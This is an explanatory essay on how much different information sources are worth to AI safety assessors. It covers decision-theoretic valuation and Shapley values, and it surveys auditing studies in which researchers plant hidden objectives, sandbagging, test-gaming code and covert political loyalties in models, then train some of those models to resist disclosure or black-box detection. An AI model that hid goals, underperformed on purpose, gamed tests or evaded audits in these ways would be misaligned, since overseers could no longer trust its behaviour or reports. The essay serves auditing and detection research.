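Releasing a hazardous model carries a loss of 100 and delaying a loss of 12, so the developer should delay whenever the probability of hazard is above 12%. Under this rule, the developer delays in 30.8% of cases and releases a hazardous model in 0.8%, for an expected loss of 0.308 × 12 + 0.008 × 100 = 4.50. Without information the expected loss was 10, so the two sources together are worth 5.50.

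Their stand-alone values, 4.88 and 4.74, add up to 9.62, but together the sources are worth only 5.50 because either could provide most of the benefit. Telemetry adds only 5.50 − 4.88 = 0.62 for a developer who has the evaluation, and the evaluation adds only 5.50 − 4.74 = 0.76 for one who has the telemetry. If the evaluation raises an alarm, the developer will delay release regardless of what the telemetry shows, so telemetry changes the decision only when it alone raises an alarm. In those cases it prevents losses of 0.012 × 100 = 1.20 from hazardous releases but causes losses of 0.048 × 12 = 0.58 from delays, for a net gain of 0.62.

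So two sources can overlap heavily in value even if their errors are unrelated. Related errors change how much telemetry adds. It would add nothing if it missed every hazardous model that the evaluation missed and all its false alarms coincided with the evaluation's. If the two sources never missed the same hazardous model, and their false alarms stayed independent, telemetry would add 1.33.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

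The leave-one-out value of a source is the loss in quality when an assessor removes only that source. With two sources, this is 0.76 for the evaluation and 0.62 for the telemetry. These add up to 1.38, much less than 5.50, because neither value includes the benefit that the other source could have supplied.

The Shapley value shares out the whole benefit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. It averages a source's marginal value over every order in which an assessor could add the sources. The evaluation adds 4.88 if it comes first and 0.76 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (4.88 + 0.76)/2 = 2.82. For the telemetry it is (4.74 + 0.62)/2 = 2.68. For n sources, the formula is

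Shapley value of x = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources, |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the quality of an assessment made with S.

The formula needs a value for every possible set of sources. The seven kinds of source described at the start give 128 sets, so measuring them all in an experiment would take 128 groups of assessors. Leave-one-out values would take only eight groups, one with every source and seven that each lack a different one.

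### What an exact copy does to the ranking

Suppose a second supplier gives the developer a report with the same evaluation results. The second copy adds no information, so removing either copy leaves the value of the set unchanged. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out value of zero.

Three sources can arrive in six orders. Each copy comes first in two of them and adds 4.88. In one order it comes after the telemetry but before the other copy, and adds 0.76. In the remaining three it comes after the other copy and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is (2 × 4.88 + 0.76)/6 = 1.75. Telemetry comes first in two orders, adding 4.74, and follows at least one copy in the other four, adding 0.62, so its Shapley value is (2 × 4.74 + 4 × 0.62)/6 = 2.00. The two copies' Shapley values total 3.51, compared with 2.82 for the single evaluation.

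| Method | Evaluation | Copy | Telemetry | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.74 | Both copies, then telemetry |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | Telemetry, then both copies |
| Shapley value | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 | Telemetry, then both copies |
| Greedy selection (add the most useful remaining source) | 4.88 | 0 | 0.62 | Evaluation, telemetry, copy |

Every method ranked the evaluation first before the copy was added. The methods now give three different rankings, all calculated correctly. Stand-alone value is right for an assessor who can have only one source. Leave-one-out value is right for an assessor who has every source and wants to drop one, but it is unsafe for dropping several, because an assessor who saw that each copy scored zero and dropped both would lose 0.76. Greedy selection suits an assessor who starts with no sources and adds them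 one at a time.

The Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit, rewards duplication. If the supplier submitted nine copies, the copies would receive 4.47 in total and telemetry's value would fall to 1.04. A developer who paid suppliers by Shapley value would encourage them to split their reports.

Grouping all copies as one source removes this problem. The values return to 2.82 and 2.68, and the leave-one-out values to 0.76 and 0.62. Grouping is the better choice when the assessor knows that several documents have the same origin, for example when staff compile an incident log from telemetry. Partial overlap makes grouping harder, because someone has to decide where one group ends.

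Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) consider an outcome that depends on one input, and all the other inputs are exact copies of it. The important input has a leave-one-out value of zero. Its Shapley value is its true importance divided by the number of inputs, which is also close to zero if there are many. In another case, the outcome depends on every input except one, which is a copy of the rest. That input has a leave-one-out value of zero but can have a large Shapley value. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated inputs.

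They also question the conditions that Shapley used to justify his formula, such as the requirement that the shares add up to the total, which they see no reason to expect when inputs interact. The formula also averages over every subset, including poor ones that nobody would use, and this is also a problem for safety assessments. If an assessor will always have some evaluation results, the value of telemetry without them is irrelevant, yet in the two-source example it accounts for 4.74/2 = 2.37 of telemetry's Shapley value of 2.68.

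Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the leave-one-out value by the part of the input's variation that the other inputs can't predict. They also consider a fuller correction, which estimates how important an input would be if it were independent of the rest, but this requires predictions for combinations of inputs that rarely occur. To estimate what telemetry would be worth if it were unrelated to the evaluation, researchers would need many models on which the two disagree, and without them the estimate would depend on guesswork.

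Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that zero is technically the correct leave-one-out value for a copied input, but their main worry is that readers will conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on that input. This is less serious for an assessor deciding what to cancel, who needs exactly that zero, provided they recalculate after each cancellation. Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest a way to explore partial overlap: start with one input, add the input most correlated with it, and recalculate the leave-one-out value of the growing group. In the release example, the value is 0 for the evaluation alone, because its copy remains, 0.76 for the evaluation and its copy together, and 5.50 when telemetry is added to the group.

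### Substitutes and complements

Two sources are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who has the other, and complements if each is worth more. Chen and Waggoner (2017) illustrate this in *Informational Substitutes* with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and neither alone shows whether they are.

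Incident counts and usage volume complement each other in the same way. Suppose a hazardous agent causes one incident in 1,000 sessions and an acceptable one causes one in 10,000. A log of 50 incidents could come from a hazardous agent with about 50,000 sessions or an acceptable one with about 500,000. If those two levels of use are equally likely, the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the assessor's view of which agent it is. The number of sessions alone is not evidence about safety either. With both figures, the assessor can calculate the incident rate. For example, 50 incidents in 50,000 sessions is ten times the number expected from an acceptable agent.

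*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the extreme case. Two coins land independently, and the event happens if they show different faces. Seeing one coin leaves the probability at 50%, so it does not improve the expected Brier score. Seeing both settles the outcome and improves the score by 0.25, the largest improvement possible for an even chance.

Two sources can be substitutes for one decision but not for another. The evaluation and the telemetry were strong substitutes when the delay cost was 12, but the same calculation gives a different result at other delay costs.

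| Cost of delay | Evaluation alone | Telemetry alone | Both together | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0 | 1.97 | Complements |
| 12 | 4.88 | 4.74 | 5.50 | Substitutes |
| 40 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.52 | Complements |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 | Complements |

At a delay cost of 60, the developer should delay only if the probability of hazard is above 60%. An alarm from one source alone doesn't raise the probability that far, but alarms from both raise it to 84%. An assessor who ranked the sources by stand-alone value would have discarded both.

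*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition that requires the relationship between signals to hold in every decision problem. It shows how to test for this by using Blackwell's method to compare two specially constructed signals. Chen and Waggoner define the terms for one decision at a time, and find that, outside trivial cases, signals are almost never substitutes for every decision. Anyone claiming that telemetry makes evaluations redundant therefore needs to say for what purpose, as does anyone claiming that one is more informative than the other.

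Chen and Waggoner also show that a relationship between two whole signals may not hold for their parts. Suppose a company has two files that both give the number of monitor alerts. One also lists incidents, and the other also gives the number of sessions. For a decision that depends mostly on the alerts, the files are substitutes, and an assessor might reasonably ask for only one. But the incident list and the session count are complements, because the assessor needs both to calculate the incident rate. Asking for particular figures can therefore be better than asking for particular documents.

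### Choosing sources on a budget

An assessor with limited money can add sources greedily. At each step, they calculate how much value each remaining source would add to those already chosen, divide it by the source's cost, and take the source with the highest ratio. In the earlier cost example, analysing existing telemetry cost 0.5 units, and the evaluation cost 3, including a month of waiting. Telemetry gives 4.74/0.5 = 9.5 units of value per unit of cost and the evaluation gives 4.88/3 = 1.6, so the assessor takes the telemetry first. The evaluation looked worth buying on its own, with a net value of 1.88, but after the telemetry it would add only 0.76 for a cost of 3, so the assessor should stop.

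If the sources are substitutes and the assessor can take a fixed number of them, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Chen and Waggoner show that efficient methods with the same guarantee exist when sources differ in cost and the budget is fixed. Simply ranking sources by value per unit of cost doesn't provide this guarantee, because a nearly worthless source that costs almost nothing may come first and leave slightly too little money for a much more valuable one. The assessor can easily guard against this by comparing the greedy selection with the best single affordable source.

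No such guarantee exists for complements. Chen and Waggoner prove that, in general, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without checking an enormous number of combinations. At a delay cost of 60, each source adds nothing on its own, so the greedy rule stops immediately and misses a gain of 1.38. An assessor who suspects that two sources are complements should therefore price and value them as a single item. Incident counts and usage volume are an obvious pair. Seven sources form only 21 pairs, though estimating a value for each may still take a lot of work.

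### Why ten sources can be worth less than two

The calculations above treat each source as an alarm. Many sources instead estimate a number, such as how often a model invents a citation. Suppose n sources estimate the same rate, each with an error variance of σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the average of the n estimates has variance

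[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be equally precise:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for estimates with normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low". The formula has the same correction factor as the one for prompts written from a shared template, but applies it to sources.

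| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, so two independent sources would be better than all ten. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) also stresses that another correlated expert usually adds little.

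An assessor should therefore sometimes prefer a less accurate source. Suppose they have one estimate with an error variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate estimate whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first reduces the variance to 0.90, while adding an independent estimate with an error variance of 2 reduces it to 0.67. A noisy survey of users could therefore be more useful than another careful test by the same laboratory.

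The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and equally correlated. When accuracies differ, a strong correlation can even help, because the difference between two estimates then reveals their shared error. This works only if the assessor knows the correlation precisely, which is rare for AI safety data. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between expert judges varies widely by field, so using a figure from another field is risky.

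Shared data is a common cause of correlation, and *Combining Overlapping Information* examines how a decision maker should handle experts who have some of the same information. For example, if two evaluators each report a failure rate from 400 tests and 300 of those tests are the same, their reports cover 500 different tests, not 800. If the assessor receives only the two rates, their errors have a correlation of 0.75, and the average is as precise as a rate from 457 independent tests. With the result of every test, the assessor could count each one once and get the precision of all 500.

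Changing who does the assessing may also help. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, researchers asked people to estimate correlations and averaged the answers. Averaging more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging more methods used by the same expert. Estimating correlations is quite unlike testing an AI model, but the result gives some reason to prefer a test by a second team to a second test by the same team.

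### When a second argument adds little or lowers confidence

Engineers who certify critical software sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, or "legs". *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) compares this with installing two different components so that one can take over if the other fails. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to examine the comparison.

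Littlewood and Wright consider the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One source of evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, judged by an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The other is a formal proof that the software meets its specification. The same misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both the oracle and the specification wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst in that case, which is that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that a system always passes verification against a faulty specification.

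In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give only 1.4%.

Another example shows how much the shared assumption matters. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the proof succeeds, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that case. More tests would not reduce the 9.8%, since the faulty oracle would pass those too, so an independent check of the oracle would be far more useful.

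Evidence that is persuasive alone may add almost nothing to other evidence. With a third set of assumptions, 19,921 tests without a failure raise confidence in the claim from 59% to 71% on their own, but only from 67.018% to 67.025% when added to a successful proof.

A good result can even lower confidence. In one example, an expert begins 99.6% confident in the claim, the system passes 17,921 tests, and the expert's confidence falls to 67%. Under the expert's prior beliefs, a typical system built to a correct specification would have failed about seven times. The expert therefore has reason to suspect that the oracle is missing failures, and the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. This makes the expert doubt the specification more, and therefore the system.

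The same can happen when each leg is reassuring on its own. Starting from 80% confidence, the proof alone raises it to 96.6% and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%. Together they raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests makes the remaining doubt about 88 times as large. Passing verification is evidence that the specification is wrong, because in this example all systems would pass against a faulty specification but fewer than 1% would pass against a correct one.

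Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for extreme numbers, and they don't say whether real experts hold such beliefs. Some of the beliefs look implausible, such as near-certainty that a specification is correct. Their pessimistic assumptions about faulty oracles and specifications may also exaggerate the effect. But the mechanism requires only a result that would be surprisingly good if the test were sound. An AI evaluator could see such a result when a model passes every item on a test where similar models usually fail some items. The automated grader may be broken, or the model may have recognised the test.

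These examples are consistent with the theorem that free information can't worsen an ideal reasoner's decisions on average, because lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. If the specification is doubtful, an assessor who becomes less confident after the proof is better informed than before. A source that often lowers confidence for good reasons may be among the most valuable, so assessors shouldn't rank sources by how much reassurance they provide.

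A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about cyber misuse in which several independent claims must all be true. With ten such claims, each held with 95% confidence, overall confidence is only about 60%. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better. On Littlewood and Wright's figures, the benefit would depend mainly on whether those arguments share an assumption. For instance, two evaluations scored by the same automated grader would both miss harmful behaviour that the grader couldn't recognise.

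## Experiments that withhold information from auditors

The release examples used invented detection rates. Researchers can measure real ones by hiding a known fault in a model and giving different auditors different information about the model. If two groups of auditors differ only in whether they can read the training data, the difference between their detection rates is the marginal value of the training data for that task.

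### How the experiments work

The researcher first trains a fault into a model, such as a secret political bias, and checks that it appears in the intended conditions. Researchers usually call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The researcher then decides what each group of auditors may see. Some might only chat with the model, while others also get its weights or its training data. The auditors don't know what the fault is, and in stricter experiments they don't know whether there is one. After a fixed amount of work, they report what they think is wrong, and someone who knows the answer scores the reports.

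Blinding is essential because an auditor who already suspected the right fault could find signs of it in almost any source. Equal time and random assignment keep a source from looking useful just because a stronger or harder-working team had it. Some of the models should have no planted fault, since otherwise an auditor who condemned every model would get a perfect score. Anthropic followed this pattern to test the audit it runs before releasing a model. A human auditor, working with an AI agent, had to say which of five models were saboteurs. Three were, but Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage, so the exercise tested only whether the audit could catch an obvious case.

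A person can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can repeat the audit from scratch any number of times, and several of the larger experiments use agents as auditors. These experiments show how much an information source helps the agent used, which may differ from how much it would help an experienced human team.

The researcher also has to specify what each group receives, because the usual labels are ambiguous. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access to include the training data and training configuration as well as the internals, and grey-box access to include logs, prompts and records of tool calls but not the weights. Both definitions differ from the ones given earlier, so two experiments could report on "white-box access" after giving their auditors different information.

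### A worked example with two sources

Suppose auditors may receive a model's training data, readings of its activations, both, or neither. An experiment that tests all four combinations has a 2 by 2 factorial design. The invented figures below give the share of audits that find the fault for each combination.

| | Without activations | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Without training data | 30% | 40% |
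| With training data | 50% | 55% |

The training data raises success by 20 points for auditors without activations and by 15 points for auditors with them, an average of 17.5. Activations add 10 points alone and 5 points alongside the training data, an average of 7.5. With two sources, these averages are also the Shapley values, and they add up to the 25-point gain from providing both.

The interaction is the change in one source's effect when the auditor also has the other, here 15 − 20 = −5 points. The negative sign means the sources are weak substitutes.

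Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the chance errors of all four cells. A success rate p estimated from n audits has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so

standard error of the interaction = √[(0.21 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.2475)/n]

With 100 audits in each cell, the interaction's standard error is 9.7 points, about twice the size of the interaction. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a 5-point interaction therefore takes about 3,000 audits per cell, or 12,000 in all. Detecting the average effect of the training data takes only about 61 per cell, because that effect is larger and its standard error is half as big.

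An assessor who already has the training data and is deciding whether to request activations needs to measure the gap between 50% and 55%. Detecting that gap takes about 1,600 audits in each of the two cells. A small experiment can therefore identify a source with a large effect, but finding no significant benefit is weak evidence that a source is useless.

### Games with human auditors

Human teams have always run far fewer than 61 audits per cell. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing the reward models, the programs that score its answers in training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams with different access looked for this aim and three found it.

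Four teams are too few to show which information mattered. Suppose the team that failed was the only one without the weights and training data. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this team. The team might also have been the least skilled, or have spent its time on a bad first guess.

A later experiment with the same model suggests that an auditor's skill matters a great deal. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an AI agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and inspecting internals. The agent found the hidden aim in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, success rose to 42% with the same sources of information.

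*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run largely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which of them sandbagged, or concealed a capability during a test. The blue team's access was widened partway through. Two models sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

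In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
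|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

By the referee's standard, the team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Its average Brier score improved from 0.63 to 0.45, but it would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably reported more extreme probabilities than it believed, which would have made these scores worse.

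Training access exposed Cedar because training on a single correct worked answer restored its full performance. But benign models sometimes improved after the same training, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team also ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train Oak on the hacking challenges, and later analysis suggests that this training would have corrected its errors on both models. The small net gain therefore reflects the 80-hour limit as much as the value of training access. The design also can't separate the effect of the new access from that of the additional hours, because the same people examined the same models a second time.

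Phase one took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, the 12,000 audits in the worked example would take 384,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work.

### AuditBench

AI agents make experiments of this size possible. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on synthetic documents that described it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to reveal the behaviour under questioning. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

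The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any guess correct. The agent always had ordinary chat, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. With 16 runs per model, each configuration had 896 runs, and the whole experiment had more than 11,000.

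| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Generating user messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all control the form of the model's input. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user message generation, it writes the user's next turn instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and runs them as a batch. Without scaffolding, the same tools were no better than chat.

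Petri is a program that tests a model in simulated scenarios, and the agent could read the 50 most worrying transcripts. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's activations to push it towards honest answers, and the agent saw the altered reply beside the normal one.

The 22.5-point gain from scaffolded text completion is far too large to be due to chance. The 4.6-point loss from the Petri transcripts is less certain. It would be about two standard errors if all the runs were independent, but runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. The experiment also sampled only 14 faults, so its results may not generalise to others.

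Which source works better depends on the behaviour. With the Petri transcripts, the agent identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified a hidden concern about animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 for chat. These differences matter when an assessor who has run one chat audit is choosing a second audit. If runs were independent and equally likely to succeed on every version of a behaviour, a second chat audit would raise the average chance of finding these two behaviours to 73%. An audit with the Petri transcripts would raise it to 85%, despite its lower overall score. The contrast between these two behaviours is unusually sharp, so the benefit across all 14 is probably smaller.

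AuditBench measures each tool's marginal value for an auditor who otherwise has only chat. It does not show what a tool adds for an auditor who already has several others. Testing every combination of 12 tools, a full factorial design, would require 4,096 configurations, or about 3.7 million runs with the same number of runs per configuration.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents, with the milder training against disclosure, were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across configurations. The average was 22.2% for models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against disclosure. On those models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, whichever training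 against disclosure they had received. This may be because the tool has the model continue a document, which is how the model learned the behaviour. An auditor who did not know how a model had acquired a fault could not assume that the same tool would work best.

### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

Several AuditBench tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They could measure this gap because they also tested the tools separately, using a classifier that was given the hidden behaviour and judged whether each piece of output pointed towards it. The classifier's task is much easier than an audit, since recognising evidence for a known fault takes less insight than thinking of the fault.

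In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped largely by handling these tools for the agent.

A tool could also distract the agent. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as when it had chat alone. In half of the runs where it read them, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that rarely came up otherwise. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort following these false leads.

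In other cases the agent saw the evidence but did not work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that reads activations picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this pattern directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

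Human auditors can have the same problem. In phase one of the sandbagging game, the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying on the probes, but it did not trust them enough to do so. The probes had given false alarms on benign models that behaved oddly, and the team had no good way to check which alarms were real.

Neither the agent nor the blue team reasoned perfectly, so extra information could hurt their performance. The result of a withholding experiment therefore depends on the auditor's ability to use a source as well as on the source's value, and a low score may be a reason to improve software or training rather than to reduce access. Scaffolding raised the value of text completion from about zero to 22.5 points without changing the information available, so a ranking based on the unscaffolded tools would have listed the most useful one as nearly worthless.

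### How much access to a model's internals adds

AuditBench provides the best evidence for doubting the value of white-box access. Five of its tools read or altered activations, and none matched the best black-box tools. On document-trained models with the milder training against disclosure, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same milder training, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, the five tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

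Access to a model's internals helped more in individual cases. In one document-trained model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, chat alone found the bias in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, raised this to eight. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs, so an auditor who already had either would have gained almost nothing from the internals.

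But the winning tools were black-box only in the sense that they did not use the model's internals. The agent's ordinary chat was similar to what most commercial interfaces offer, but text completion, user-message generation and prefilling require permission to bypass or control the chat format. An outside assessor may have to negotiate for this permission, though a company should find it easier to give than a copy of the weights.

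*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies overestimate the value of model internals because the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. The experiment used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, using facts such as whether logging was switched on. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

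White-box access and honest explanations were substitutes. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as using any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by three to five points. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on what internals can add. Let I be the information they provide about the model's next decision, beyond the information in the past decisions, the explanation and the new input. If I is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), then for an auditor who uses everything optimally

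gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

If I is 0.005 nats, for example, the gain cannot exceed five percentage points, and if I is zero there can be no gain.

The main argument for white-box access is that a model may recognise tests and behave well only in them. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) suggests training probes to predict from the model's activations whether it is in a test or in real use. If the probes do better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently, even if no tester has seen it do so. Testers cannot get this evidence by chatting with the model, though it would not show that the model uses the information.

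The sandbagging game offers some support. Taylor and colleagues found that probes indicated deception significantly better than black-box methods in one of the sandbagging models. However, the comparison somewhat favored probes, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box methods but was not allowed to train them against detectors that read internals. A malicious developer could do both.

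Training data may be more useful than model internals for finding some faults. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence and sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user had expressed suitably extreme views. They then varied what the auditors knew. When auditors who did not know the politician's name used five scripted black-box techniques, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew which conditions activated it.

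On the medium-sized model, auditors succeeded 0% of the time when they knew only the conditions, about 3% when they knew only the politician, and 18% when they knew both. Knowing both facts therefore helped more than the separate gains from each combined. Part of the 18% came from leading questions, since the same questions about other politicians produced apparent loyalty 4% to 8% of the time. Lamerton and Roger do not consider the audit with both facts realistic, because the auditor already knows the answer.

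Lamerton and Roger also had a model rate how concerning the conversations were in random samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful ones. When about 3% did, one of the three with the highest rating was harmful. A single such conversation could prompt an investigation and reveal the politician's name, which the black-box auditors lacked. But these numbers are small, the planted conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write training data that looks innocent. Their study supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show that access to activations in particular is valuable, because they tested no methods that read model internals.

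*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested model internals as a source of information about behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers searched real conversations for unexpected responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause, using the measured effect of each edit as the ground truth. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in one of 30.

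An AI agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a program that describes activations in plain language. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two models tested, and the same was true of predictors from two other companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that the feature caused the behaviour. The plain-language descriptions included this causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

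The study let the agent read internals but not alter them, because altering them could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against methods that intervene on a model. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could test the edit instead of predicting its effect. Internals are most useful when no such experiment is possible, for example when judging whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Failure on easier questions makes success at that task less likely but does not rule it out.

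In these studies, reading activations usually added little for an auditor who could question the model thoroughly. The largest gains came from controlling the model's input, training the model and examining its training data. An assessor looking for hidden tendencies could reasonably request these before activation readings, unless the main worry is that the model recognises tests.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

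All of these rankings except the one from Karvonen and colleagues come from faults that researchers planted. There is good evidence that the way a fault enters a model affects which source reveals it, so the others probably don't apply to real models.

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Researchers usually create them by training a finished model intensively on one behaviour, which can leave a trace in the activations even when the model is doing something unrelated. An auditor can then look for a concept that doesn't fit the task. Karvonen and colleagues say natural behaviours lack this clue, because their cause is often an ordinary feature of the prompt, such as a parameter name. They suggest this is one reason activation tools helped in earlier auditing games but not in their own study.

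In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the training method. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The tools' success at reading the quirk still varied widely among these models, which suggests that tools respond to more than the strength of a behaviour. The ranking of the training methods by tool success also changed from one quirk to another.

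In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it in a separate stage at the end. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained ordinary models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk, so that they learned it too. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirk directly. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

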